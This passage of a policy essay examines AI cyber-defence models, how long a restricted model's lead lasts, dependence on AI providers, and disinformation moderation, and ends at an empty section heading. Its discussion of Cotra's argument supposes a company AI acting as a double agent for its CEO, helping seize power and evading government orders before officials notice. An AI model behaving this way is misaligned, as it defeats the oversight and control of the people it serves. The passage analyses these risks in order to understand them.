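The lag in hacking seems to be somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a figure of six to seven months. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it in October or November 2026, when maintainers had fixed about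 an eighth of the flaws reported to them. The date may be later, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead when it appeared.

Even if attackers are certain to gain dangerous AI capabilities, it matters a great deal when they do. By the summer, some observers had already given up on restriction. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

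To illustrate how much a head start helps defenders, suppose that finding a set of flaws and writing the fixes takes 60 days, during which every system stays exposed. Users then install the fixes, halving the share of unpatched systems every 60 days. With a head start of T days, where T is at least 60, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is ½ raised to the power (T − 60)/60.

| Head start | Systems still exposed |
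|---|---|
| 2 months | 100% |
| 3 months | 71% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 7 months | 18% |

A six-month head start leaves 25 percent of systems exposed, and a three-month one leaves 71 percent. The first two months protect nobody, so halving the head start cuts the benefit by more than half. Faster repairs are as valuable as a longer head start. If both 60-day periods shrank to 30 days, a three-month head start would also leave only 25 percent exposed.

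The assumptions are probably too optimistic for many organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos sparks governance fears over cyber risk* (Knowles, 2026) cites an engineer at the security company Veracode as saying that organisations take more than five months on average to fix flaws. If installing the fixes took five months on average in this example, the unpatched share would halve about every 104 days, and a six-month head start would leave about 45 percent exposed. The calculation also assumes that every flaw gets a fix, which is far from true of open-source software.

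Publishing a fix can even help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is the kind of frequently updated software that Hendrycks and colleagues considered relatively safe. Defenders who use a head start to publish thousands of fixes therefore need to get them to users quickly.

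How long a lead lasts also depends on how followers catch up. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen in 2018 that customers might copy a system this way. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

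The disagreement over distillation affects the case for trusted access. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese developers' progress, vetting customers should lengthen the defenders' head start, because fewer people can collect the restricted model's answers. If those developers would have made most of their progress anyway, vetting still keeps criminals away from the restricted model but does little to delay comparable Chinese models.

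### Whether defenders needed a restricted model

Some security companies doubted that Mythos Preview had been far ahead. Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, which runs a competing system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight small or cheap models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had publicised in FreeBSD, another operating system, along with some context. All eight found the flaw. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open model worked out the whole problem, but another described the code as robust.

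These models had a much easier task than Mythos, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out. They were told which part of the code to examine and given hints, whereas Mythos had to search entire projects. Fort had acknowledged that the tests didn't show that small models could find and exploit the flaws unaided. At a reader's suggestion, Fort also tested six models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code, and only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone. A tool that keeps reporting repaired code as dangerous would add to the overload that maintainers already complain about.

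AISLE's full system is better evidence for Fort's view. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that the system examined FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own search and found three more flaws, which FreeBSD's developers confirmed.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more realistic test, though Vidoc also sells security tools. Its researchers chose the files, but the models decided how to divide them and searched each part. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both public at the time, found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. Only Claude found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Searching a file cost less than $30. The researchers didn't try to reproduce Mythos's complete attack on FreeBSD.

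Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) resolves much of the dispute by separating the skill of discovering a flaw from that of building an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit building, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that trend.

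The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

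This distinction both strengthens and weakens the case for restricting Mythos. Attackers need working exploits, and Mythos was furthest ahead at building them, so restricting it did deny attackers something. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, and they could already use public models for much of that work. Exploits help defenders too, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and spares them from checking false alarms. Still, a policy that made flaw-finding widely available and restricted only exploit building would fit the evidence better than one that restricted both. The October tiers partly do this, since Anthropic requires much more proof from those who want to build attack tools.

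### Who gets protected first

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie called Anthropic's decision to hold the model back evidence of seriousness, but objected to how the company had done it. They argued that a private firm was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that when it overlooked a flaw in a hospital's software, people who had no say would be harmed. They also objected that Anthropic had published its successes without saying how often the model raised false alarms.

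Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint about evidence. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and a real flaw may still be too minor for a maintainer to fix. Schneier on Security's June follow-up, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic still withheld the details. Some of this secrecy is justified because a full description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That doesn't excuse withholding totals or failing to explain why two of the company's own counts disagree.

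Schneier and Lie also warned about specialised software, such as that in medical devices and industrial control systems. Mythos probably has less information about these systems than about browsers and Linux, and the large technology companies in Glasswing don't maintain them. An attacker who understood such a system could supply the missing information and use the model for the rest of the attack. Schneier and Lie wanted access for academic researchers and specialists in these fields. The June expansion added some of these industries, and since October individual researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access. Each additional user also increases the risk of a leak, which Schneier and Lie don't weigh in their essay.

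Indirect protection through Glasswing's members works well for a small firm whose computers install updates automatically. It does little for a factory whose control software no member maintains, or for a company that wrote its own programs. Both face the risk that attackers will get similar tools, but they must wait for access or make do with public models.

The premise that those with access will use it for defence has the least independent evidence behind it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic and its partners, who have more interest in repairing their own products than anyone else's. An organisation is a defender only while it uses the model for defence, and many members could also use it to attack. NATO's member states have hacking units, and Anthropic said in April that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. Anthropic's terms of use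 forbid many kinds of harm, but the company enforces them itself. In its April announcement, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. By October it had brought the US government into some of its decisions about access, but it still ran the programme.

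## How reliance on a holder for protection becomes dependence

Hospitals rely on security companies, as they do on fire brigades, because they would do the job badly themselves. Reliance on a holder of advanced AI becomes *dependence* when the protected party cannot tell whether the protection works, cannot get equally good protection elsewhere in time, and would suffer unacceptable harm if the protection suddenly stopped.

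How much a protector can demand depends largely on what its customers would lose by leaving. Suppose a hospital group buys a security service. Going without it would cost the group $10 million more next year than staying, while moving to an equally good rival would cost $2 million more. The supplier can charge up to $2 million extra before the group would do better to leave. If the rival goes out of business, that limit rises to $10 million. The supplier might also ask for patient data or political support instead of money. Customers who can't check a service may not know they have a reason to leave.

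### Fixes that last and services that stop

The harm to a customer when a protector withdraws depends largely on the kind of defence. When the US government suspended two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the flaws that Project Glasswing's members had repaired stayed repaired. A service that monitors a network for intruders, however, protects it only while running.

| Defence | What remains when access ends | How a customer can check it |
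|---|---|---|
| Repaired software flaw | The repair | Rerun the attack that used to work |
| Monitoring for intruders | Records of past alerts | Hire testers to break in |
| Filter for fraudulent messages | Old rules, which criminals learn to avoid | Send test messages |
| Defence against drones | The equipment, without software updates for new types of drone | Hold exercises |

Repairs lose some value over time because programmers introduce new flaws and better models find old ones. Suppose a hospital's software vendors introduce ten serious flaws a month and repair nine of them with the help of a leading model. If they lose access and have to use a weaker public model, they repair only five a month. After six months, the hospital has 30 new unrepaired flaws instead of six. But the vendors have had those six months to find another supplier, whereas a hospital that loses its monitoring has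 only until the next attack to replace it.

A holder that mainly supplies repairs has less bargaining power than one that supplies a continuous service, even if both use the same model. Repairs are also easier to check, since a vendor can test a repair with an older model or have its own programmers read the code. The check is imperfect, because rerunning the old attack shows that the old flaw is gone but doesn't rule out a backdoor in the new code.

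### Cotra's argument about a company far ahead

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, thinks that entire states could become dependent on a single company. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, starts from a comparison with the police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Set out in premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. As attackers use AI, defenders need AI too, for example to repair software, detect fraud and stop drones.
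2. The defenders' AI has to keep up with the strongest AI that anyone might use against them.
3. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company that is a few months ahead may soon have a system vastly more powerful than any other.
4. Police and armed forces would then have to rely on this company, even for protection from its own system.

Cotra's example is a world that has to rely entirely on Claude to protect itself from Claude. If the company had trained the system to obey its chief executive, a government that used it everywhere would in effect have double agents in every office. The company might also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons, though whether it could then seize power is a separate question. Cotra doesn't think any company has a large enough lead today to create this dependence, and describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. To prevent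 such a lead, she is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law, with a third party verifying both.

Defenders need AI when attacks are fast or numerous. Tens of thousands of flaws, for example, are too many to repair by hand. But many good defences don't depend on being as clever as the attacker. A hospital with an offline backup can restore its records however sophisticated the ransomware was. If a bank confirms every large transfer by calling the customer back on a known number, a fraudster who imitates the customer's voice perfectly gains little. When defenders need AI, a weaker model is sometimes enough. Anthropic's business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model that anyone could use.

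Whether a defence must match the strongest AI depends on who is attacking. Most criminals are limited to models they can download or trick into helping them, and the downloadable ones are about half a year behind the best at hacking. Against those criminals, a hospital can defend itself with the second- or third-best company's model. It needs the best model only if the attacker is the leading company, a government with access to that company's models, or a thief who has stolen them. Armed forces have to plan for such attackers, so the premise that a defence must match the strongest AI is much more plausible for them than for hospitals.

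Defenders also have some advantages that don't come from a better model. They can read their own source code, disconnect machines and decide who may log in. But an attacker needs to find only one way in. It isn't clear how large a gap in capability the defenders' advantages could offset, and it probably differs between a power station with few outside connections and a ministry with 50,000 email accounts.

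Even a company far ahead of its rivals would need electricity, chips, staff and permission to operate. Its home government can interfere with all of these, as the US government did when it ordered the June suspension. Cotra's conclusion would hold only if the company's AI became able to defeat or evade such orders before officials noticed and acted. Other countries are in a weaker position. The Italian government can't order a company in San Francisco to keep protecting Italian hospitals, and if Washington tells the company to stop, Italy can only appeal to Washington.

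### Whether the leader is pulling away

Cotra's point about leads rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose two companies improve their models at the same pace, with one three months behind the other. The leader's models then become good enough to double the speed of its research. By the time the follower reaches that level three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken six months at the old pace. With a tenfold speed-up, it would have made 30 months' worth. The follower is still three months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability between their models is much larger than before.

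This assumes that each company speeds up only when its own models are good enough. If both double their speed on the same day, for instance because both can rent the same AI researchers, the gap stays at what used to be three months' progress, so the follower reaches the leader's current level in six weeks.

The best outside evidence that a speed-up has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees, but did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a figure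 of 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

The estimate depends on the method. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found growth of 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. To explain that drop, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR mainly compares Anthropic with its own past, so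 Anthropic could have doubled its pace without gaining on OpenAI or Google if they had done the same.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to produce such a doubling. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each contributes half, and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate without extra compute therefore takes nine times as much work. She puts the required increase in work at four to nine times at the start of the speed-up and perhaps ten times now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. In informal polls,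 Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

If this help keeps growing with each new model, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But in her model, a follower with a quarter of the leader's AI labour would discover new methods just as fast if it had four times the computing power for experiments. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

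By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites the report as finding that AI wrote over 75 percent of the lab's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

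Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. According to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents controlled part of the computing power for Gemini research and used it to run their own experiments. They could not yet run the whole research cycle without people, and Kavukcuoglu didn't know whether the gains would compound or level off. These remarks don't contradict the October report, because AI can do much useful work without raising the overall pace if the remaining problems are getting harder. An interview with a lab's chief is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

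Google's recent history is better evidence against the idea that a leading AI company will pull too far ahead to be caught. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of returning to the top. Between 13 October and 18 November, Google launched four Gemini 4 models. DeepTech reports that one of them, which was not Google's strongest, came third in the world on a combined intelligence test. Not every company that has fallen behind could do this, since Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Still, a customer looking for a replacement needs only one or two rivals that can afford to catch up.

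So at least one company has probably sped up, but there is no good evidence that any of the top three is leaving the others behind. Outsiders might not notice if one were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only if one counts its unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. That reason suggests that Anthropic's lead depends partly on secrets, which rivals could discover or steal. With this evidence withheld, a government can't judge from public information whether it is becoming dependent on one company.

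Anthropic's public statements were a poor substitute. In August it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same document, as Brinsa describes it, the company put its central estimate just below a doubling and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

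### Ukraine and Starlink

Ukraine's armed forces communicate through Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and through its military version, Starshield. The Pentagon funds Starshield and SpaceX operates it, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026). In 2022, Musk used his control of the network to refuse a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

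On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starshield connections whenever they flew faster than about 160 kilometres per hour, and several operations failed. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day and rose again a day later. Ukraine could see at once that the service had failed, but not who was responsible. Musk and the White House both denied responsibility, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026), while sources in the Western press blamed the Trump administration. This made it hard for Ukraine even to know whom to negotiate with.

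Ukraine also did badly on the other two questions. No other network could take over at short notice. RBC-Ukraine's *Маск* reported in October that Musk said the Ukrainian front would collapse immediately without Starlink, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. The restrictions never amounted to a full shutdown, but they didn't have to be total to be useful in bargaining, because a protector that can reduce a service gradually can apply pressure without destroying the party it wants something from.

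A holder that uses this power risks driving away its other customers. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reported two weeks later that US allies were unhappy. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reported that by 1 December Ukraine was finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanted their own systems. A threat to withdraw service works best against customers who can't leave soon, but each use of it gives all customers a reason to start preparing to leave.

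An AI company could reduce its service in the same gradual way, and customers would find it harder to notice. A drone pilot knows when the connection drops, but a software vendor may never learn that a model has stopped reporting one kind of flaw. But AI customers can currently switch much more easily than Ukraine could, because several companies sell comparable models, whereas a rival to Starlink has to put thousands of satellites into orbit. Customers would lose that advantage if one company's models became far better than the rest.

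### Allies under a nuclear guarantee

About 30 countries without nuclear weapons, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, rely on an American promise to defend them, by nuclear retaliation if necessary. None of them can test the promise. In 1961, the French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

The guarantee can deter an attack even if the allies doubt it. Suppose the enemy would gain 10 from an attack and lose 1,000 from American retaliation. It should then expect a net loss from attacking if the chance of retaliation exceeds 1 percent. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, estimated that it took only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

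France at least partly replaced American protection by building its own nuclear weapons. For most other allies, this would take years and break a treaty, which gives the United States considerable bargaining power. In the 1960s, West Germany bought American weapons to offset the cost of the US troops stationed there. When South Korea secretly began working on a bomb in the 1970s, the United States got it to stop, partly by threatening to reconsider the alliance. But the South Korean case also shows that allies have bargaining power too. The United States wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, so it had a reason to keep its guarantees believable. Few customers of an AI company could credibly threaten to build a leading model of their own.

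A protector's promise is also more believable when the protector shares the danger. American troops in Germany had this effect because an attack on Germany would have killed Americans too. AI companies share their customers' risk to a lesser degree when they run the same software. Anthropic has its own reasons to want Linux repaired, but it has no such stake in the control system of a foreign waterworks.

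AI protection works differently from a nuclear guarantee. Nuclear weapons deter attacks through the threat of retaliation, and succeed if nobody ever uses them. A fraud filter has to stop real attacks every day, and one with a 5 percent chance of working would be nearly worthless. Its daily performance gives customers some evidence of how good it is, which de Gaulle could never get about the American guarantee. But an AI system usually needs access to the networks it protects, whereas American missiles could protect Germany without access to its government's email. An ally under a nuclear guarantee worries mainly that its protector will stay out of a war, while an AI company's customer also has to worry about what the company does with its access.

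## Defence against disinformation and control over speech

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive. Most of the work of stopping it falls to large technology companies, as forecasters expected in 2018, because they own the feeds, search engines and chatbots where people come across it. Social media users can't test this protection the way a hospital can test a software fix, because they don't see the posts a platform hides and so can't judge whether it was right to hide them.

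### How the defences work

A platform often begins by looking for coordinated accounts. If 300 accounts appear on the same afternoon, log in from the same few IP addresses and post the same link within minutes of one another, one operator probably runs them all. The platform can remove them for faking their identity, without deciding whether their posts are true.

Classifying content requires someone to decide what counts as disinformation. Engineers train an AI model on posts that people have rated, and the model scores each new post for how likely it is to be disinformation. The platform picks a threshold and acts on the posts that score above it.

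A platform can delete posts that spread disinformation, label them or lower their rank. A label adds a warning or a correction and leaves the post in place. A feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, with the most likely at the top. If the platform cuts a post's ranking score by 80 percent, the post stays online, but few people will scroll far enough to see it.

Signed metadata helps to prove where a picture or recording came from. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how the file was made and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file or record has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that a picture shows a real event, because people can photograph a staged scene. A screenshot also loses the record. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its models' output. It survives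 some copying, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can often leave it out.

An AI company can also refuse to write propaganda and ban the accounts that ask for it. This can stop a campaign before it publishes anything, but not if the propagandists use an open-weight model.

| Defence | Who runs it | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding coordinated accounts | Platforms, sometimes with tips from governments | Public posts, but not login data |
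| Classifying content | Platforms | Usually only the general rules |
| Lowering rank | Platforms and search engines | Very little |
| Labelling | Platforms, fact-checkers or users | The label, and often the reasons for it |
| Signed metadata | Makers of cameras and software | The signature and the record |
| Watermarks | AI companies | Often only what the company's own detector reports |
| Blocking misuse of a model | AI companies | The company's reports |

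Several parties can share the work of defending against disinformation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to pay outside organisations to check facts in the United States. According to PolitiFact, one of these organisations, Meta flagged suspicious posts and the fact-checkers chose which claims to investigate. If they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people and notified users who had already shared it. The fact-checkers published their reasons, so anyone could dispute them, but it was much harder to see how far Meta reduced a post's reach.

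### How the same tools can bury the truth

The main argument against giving a few companies or governments these tools runs as follows:

1. To protect a whole population from a falsehood, a platform must be able to make any post hard to find.
2. The tools work equally well on true posts. Somebody only has to change the list of forbidden claims, the ratings that train the classifier or the threshold.
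3. Readers don't miss a post they never knew about. Its author notices only that few people read it, which is what happens to most posts anyway.
4. Outsiders who suspect that a platform is suppressing something usually can't get the data that would settle the question.

A platform could therefore suppress true information with little risk that anyone would prove it. The argument does not establish how often platforms do this. Its fourth premise is the weakest, because employees leak documents, courts can demand them, and researchers can compare what different test accounts are shown. Suppression also works badly on famous stories. When Twitter blocked a New York Post article about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020, the newspaper protested and the decision became news. Suppressing an obscure report, such as one about a polluted river, would not draw that attention.

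Two older cases show how little users can see. Facebook altered the feeds of more than half a million people to test whether this would change the emotional tone of their own posts, which it did very slightly. The public learned of the experiment in 2014 because the researchers published it. In 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, publicly announced that Google would lower the rank of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Many people would approve of that, but someone searching for news couldn't tell how far an article had dropped, and Google could have used the same adjustment against a newspaper that had embarrassed it.

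### Where to set the threshold

Even an honest platform suppresses some legitimate posts by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that people publish a billion posts, of which 0.1 percent (one million) are disinformation. A classifier detects 95 percent of the disinformation and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It catches 950,000 disinformation posts but also flags 9.99 million legitimate ones. Over 90 percent of the flagged posts are legitimate, because legitimate posts outnumber disinformation 999 to 1. At one minute per flagged post, human reviewers would need about 182,000 hours.

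The platform could raise the threshold so that it acts only on posts with very high scores. The second column below shows the results if it then catches 60 percent of the disinformation and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of legitimate posts.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation caught | 950,000 | 600,000 |
| Disinformation missed | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Legitimate posts wrongly flagged | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |

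The higher threshold lets through another 350,000 pieces of disinformation and spares almost 9.9 million legitimate posts, about 28 for each extra falsehood. This is an improvement only if burying 28 legitimate posts does more harm than letting one false story through. A better classifier would reduce the trade-off, but someone would still have to make a political choice about which errors to accept. Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* quotes the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that moderation will always involve errors and that the useful questions are how many to accept and of which kind.

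An overall error rate can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose two political camps each write half of the legitimate posts, and the classifier wrongly flags 1.5 percent of one camp's posts and 0.5 percent of the other's. The average is still 1 percent and the total 9.99 million, but one camp loses three times as many posts. The platform could report its overall accuracy truthfully and nobody outside would notice the disparity.

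Platforms can wrongly flag far fewer posts by looking for coordinated accounts first. If a platform applies the original classifier only to a million posts from suspicious accounts, and 10 percent of those are disinformation, it catches 95,000 disinformation posts and wrongly flags 9,000 others. Finding these accounts depends on information that outsiders can't see, such as login addresses.

### Protection withdrawn in 2025

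In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the recent elections a cultural tipping point towards prioritising speech, according to the Associated Press. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, initially welcomed the changes. People who had relied on the fact-checks had no say. The decision reduced both Meta's protection of users and its use of power over them, because the company gave up one way of making posts less visible, though it still controlled how posts were ranked.

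The US government was dismantling its defences at about the same time. In December 2024, Congress let funding lapse for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had occasionally passed information to social media platforms, according to Lawfare. CyberScoop reported that the memo disbanding it gave the need to free resources as a reason. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed what remained of the Global Engagement Center.

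In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The Alliance for Securing Democracy described it as the last federal body dedicated to tracking interference by foreign states. Just Security points out that the center can't formally close until 2028 by law, but the government moved many of its duties to other offices. The Brennan Center says this has fragmented the work.

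The officials who made these cuts said they were ending censorship. Rubio accused the Global Engagement Center of silencing Americans, but Defense One (2025) found no evidence for this. Gabbard's office (ODNI) called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant and said its predecessor had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the Hunter Biden laptop story. Just Security replied that the center had never recommended censoring particular sources or told citizens what to believe.

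The accusation is a version of the argument about buried truths, because officials who warn platforms about foreign propaganda could also press them to hide an inconvenient domestic story. This worry is reasonable even if these officials never did so. The government could have addressed much of the worry without ending the warnings by publishing what it told the platforms, after a delay when the information came from secret sources.

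DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* that, by October 2026, states and industry said they were getting less federal help before the midterm elections. A state election office can't easily replace that help because it has no spies abroad. It is unclear how much protection voters lost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that it is very hard to tell whether foreign influence campaigns have ever swayed an election, because many other things affect how people vote.

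### Notes written by users

Crowd-written notes take some of the judgement away from the platform. On X, formerly Twitter, users propose corrections to a post and other users rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Its published algorithm estimates each rating as

rating ≈ μ + *u* + *n* + *f·g*

where μ is the average rating, *u* is how generous the rater is, and *f·g* is how well the note's slant (*g*) matches the rater's own outlook (*f*). What remains, *n*, is the note's appeal across outlooks, and the note appears if *n* is high enough. If 95 percent of one camp and 45 percent of the other find a note helpful, it may therefore lose to one that 65 percent of each camp like, even though its average is higher.

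This makes it difficult for one faction, or for the platform's owner, to decide what gets a correction, but it also means that many false posts never get one. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that X publishes around 10 percent of proposed notes. After a year and a half in the United States, Meta's version had more than 1.4 million contributors and just over 50,000 notes, about one for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026.

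Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0 percent of them. The figure for X was 20.5 percent. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the old US programme, and that its system needs time to establish itself. Both sets of figures can be right, because users may correct many posts that fact-checkers would never have looked at. But agreement across camps is hardest to reach on politically divisive false claims, which are also the ones a propagandist would choose.

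In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board's *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, because notes often rely on it. The board had asked Meta which risks would keep notes out of a country, but Meta had not yet answered. It also wanted researchers to have access to the data before any expansion. Users can write the notes, but Meta decides where the system operates and how much outsiders learn about it.

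### What AI companies report about propagandists

Foreign influence operators use chatbots to plan and write, so AI companies can see parts of their operations that governments and platforms may miss. OpenAI published several reports on such operations in 2026. In August it described Russian accounts that promoted a fake think tank in Israel, with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that was favourable to Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

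The operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, were more successful. Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of its material themselves. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the Russian operation was the first OpenAI had disrupted whose impact it rated Category 5.

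The Russians whom OpenAI caught running an influence operation mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. These reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the operation, but the operators had a reason to exaggerate to their boss. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), the case revealed influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. AI doesn't seem to have been essential to the operation, which relied on real employees and false identities. The operators could probably have written their reports without a chatbot.

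Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's judgement about who was behind the accounts and which operations to report. This matters most when the company has an interest in the subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI needs more data centres, but it had a good reason to ban accounts that hid who was behind them, whether or not the comments were true. However, reports like this can make Americans with the same complaint look like foreign agents, and OpenAI alone decides which campaigns about its own industry the public hears about.

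### Grok and its owner's instructions

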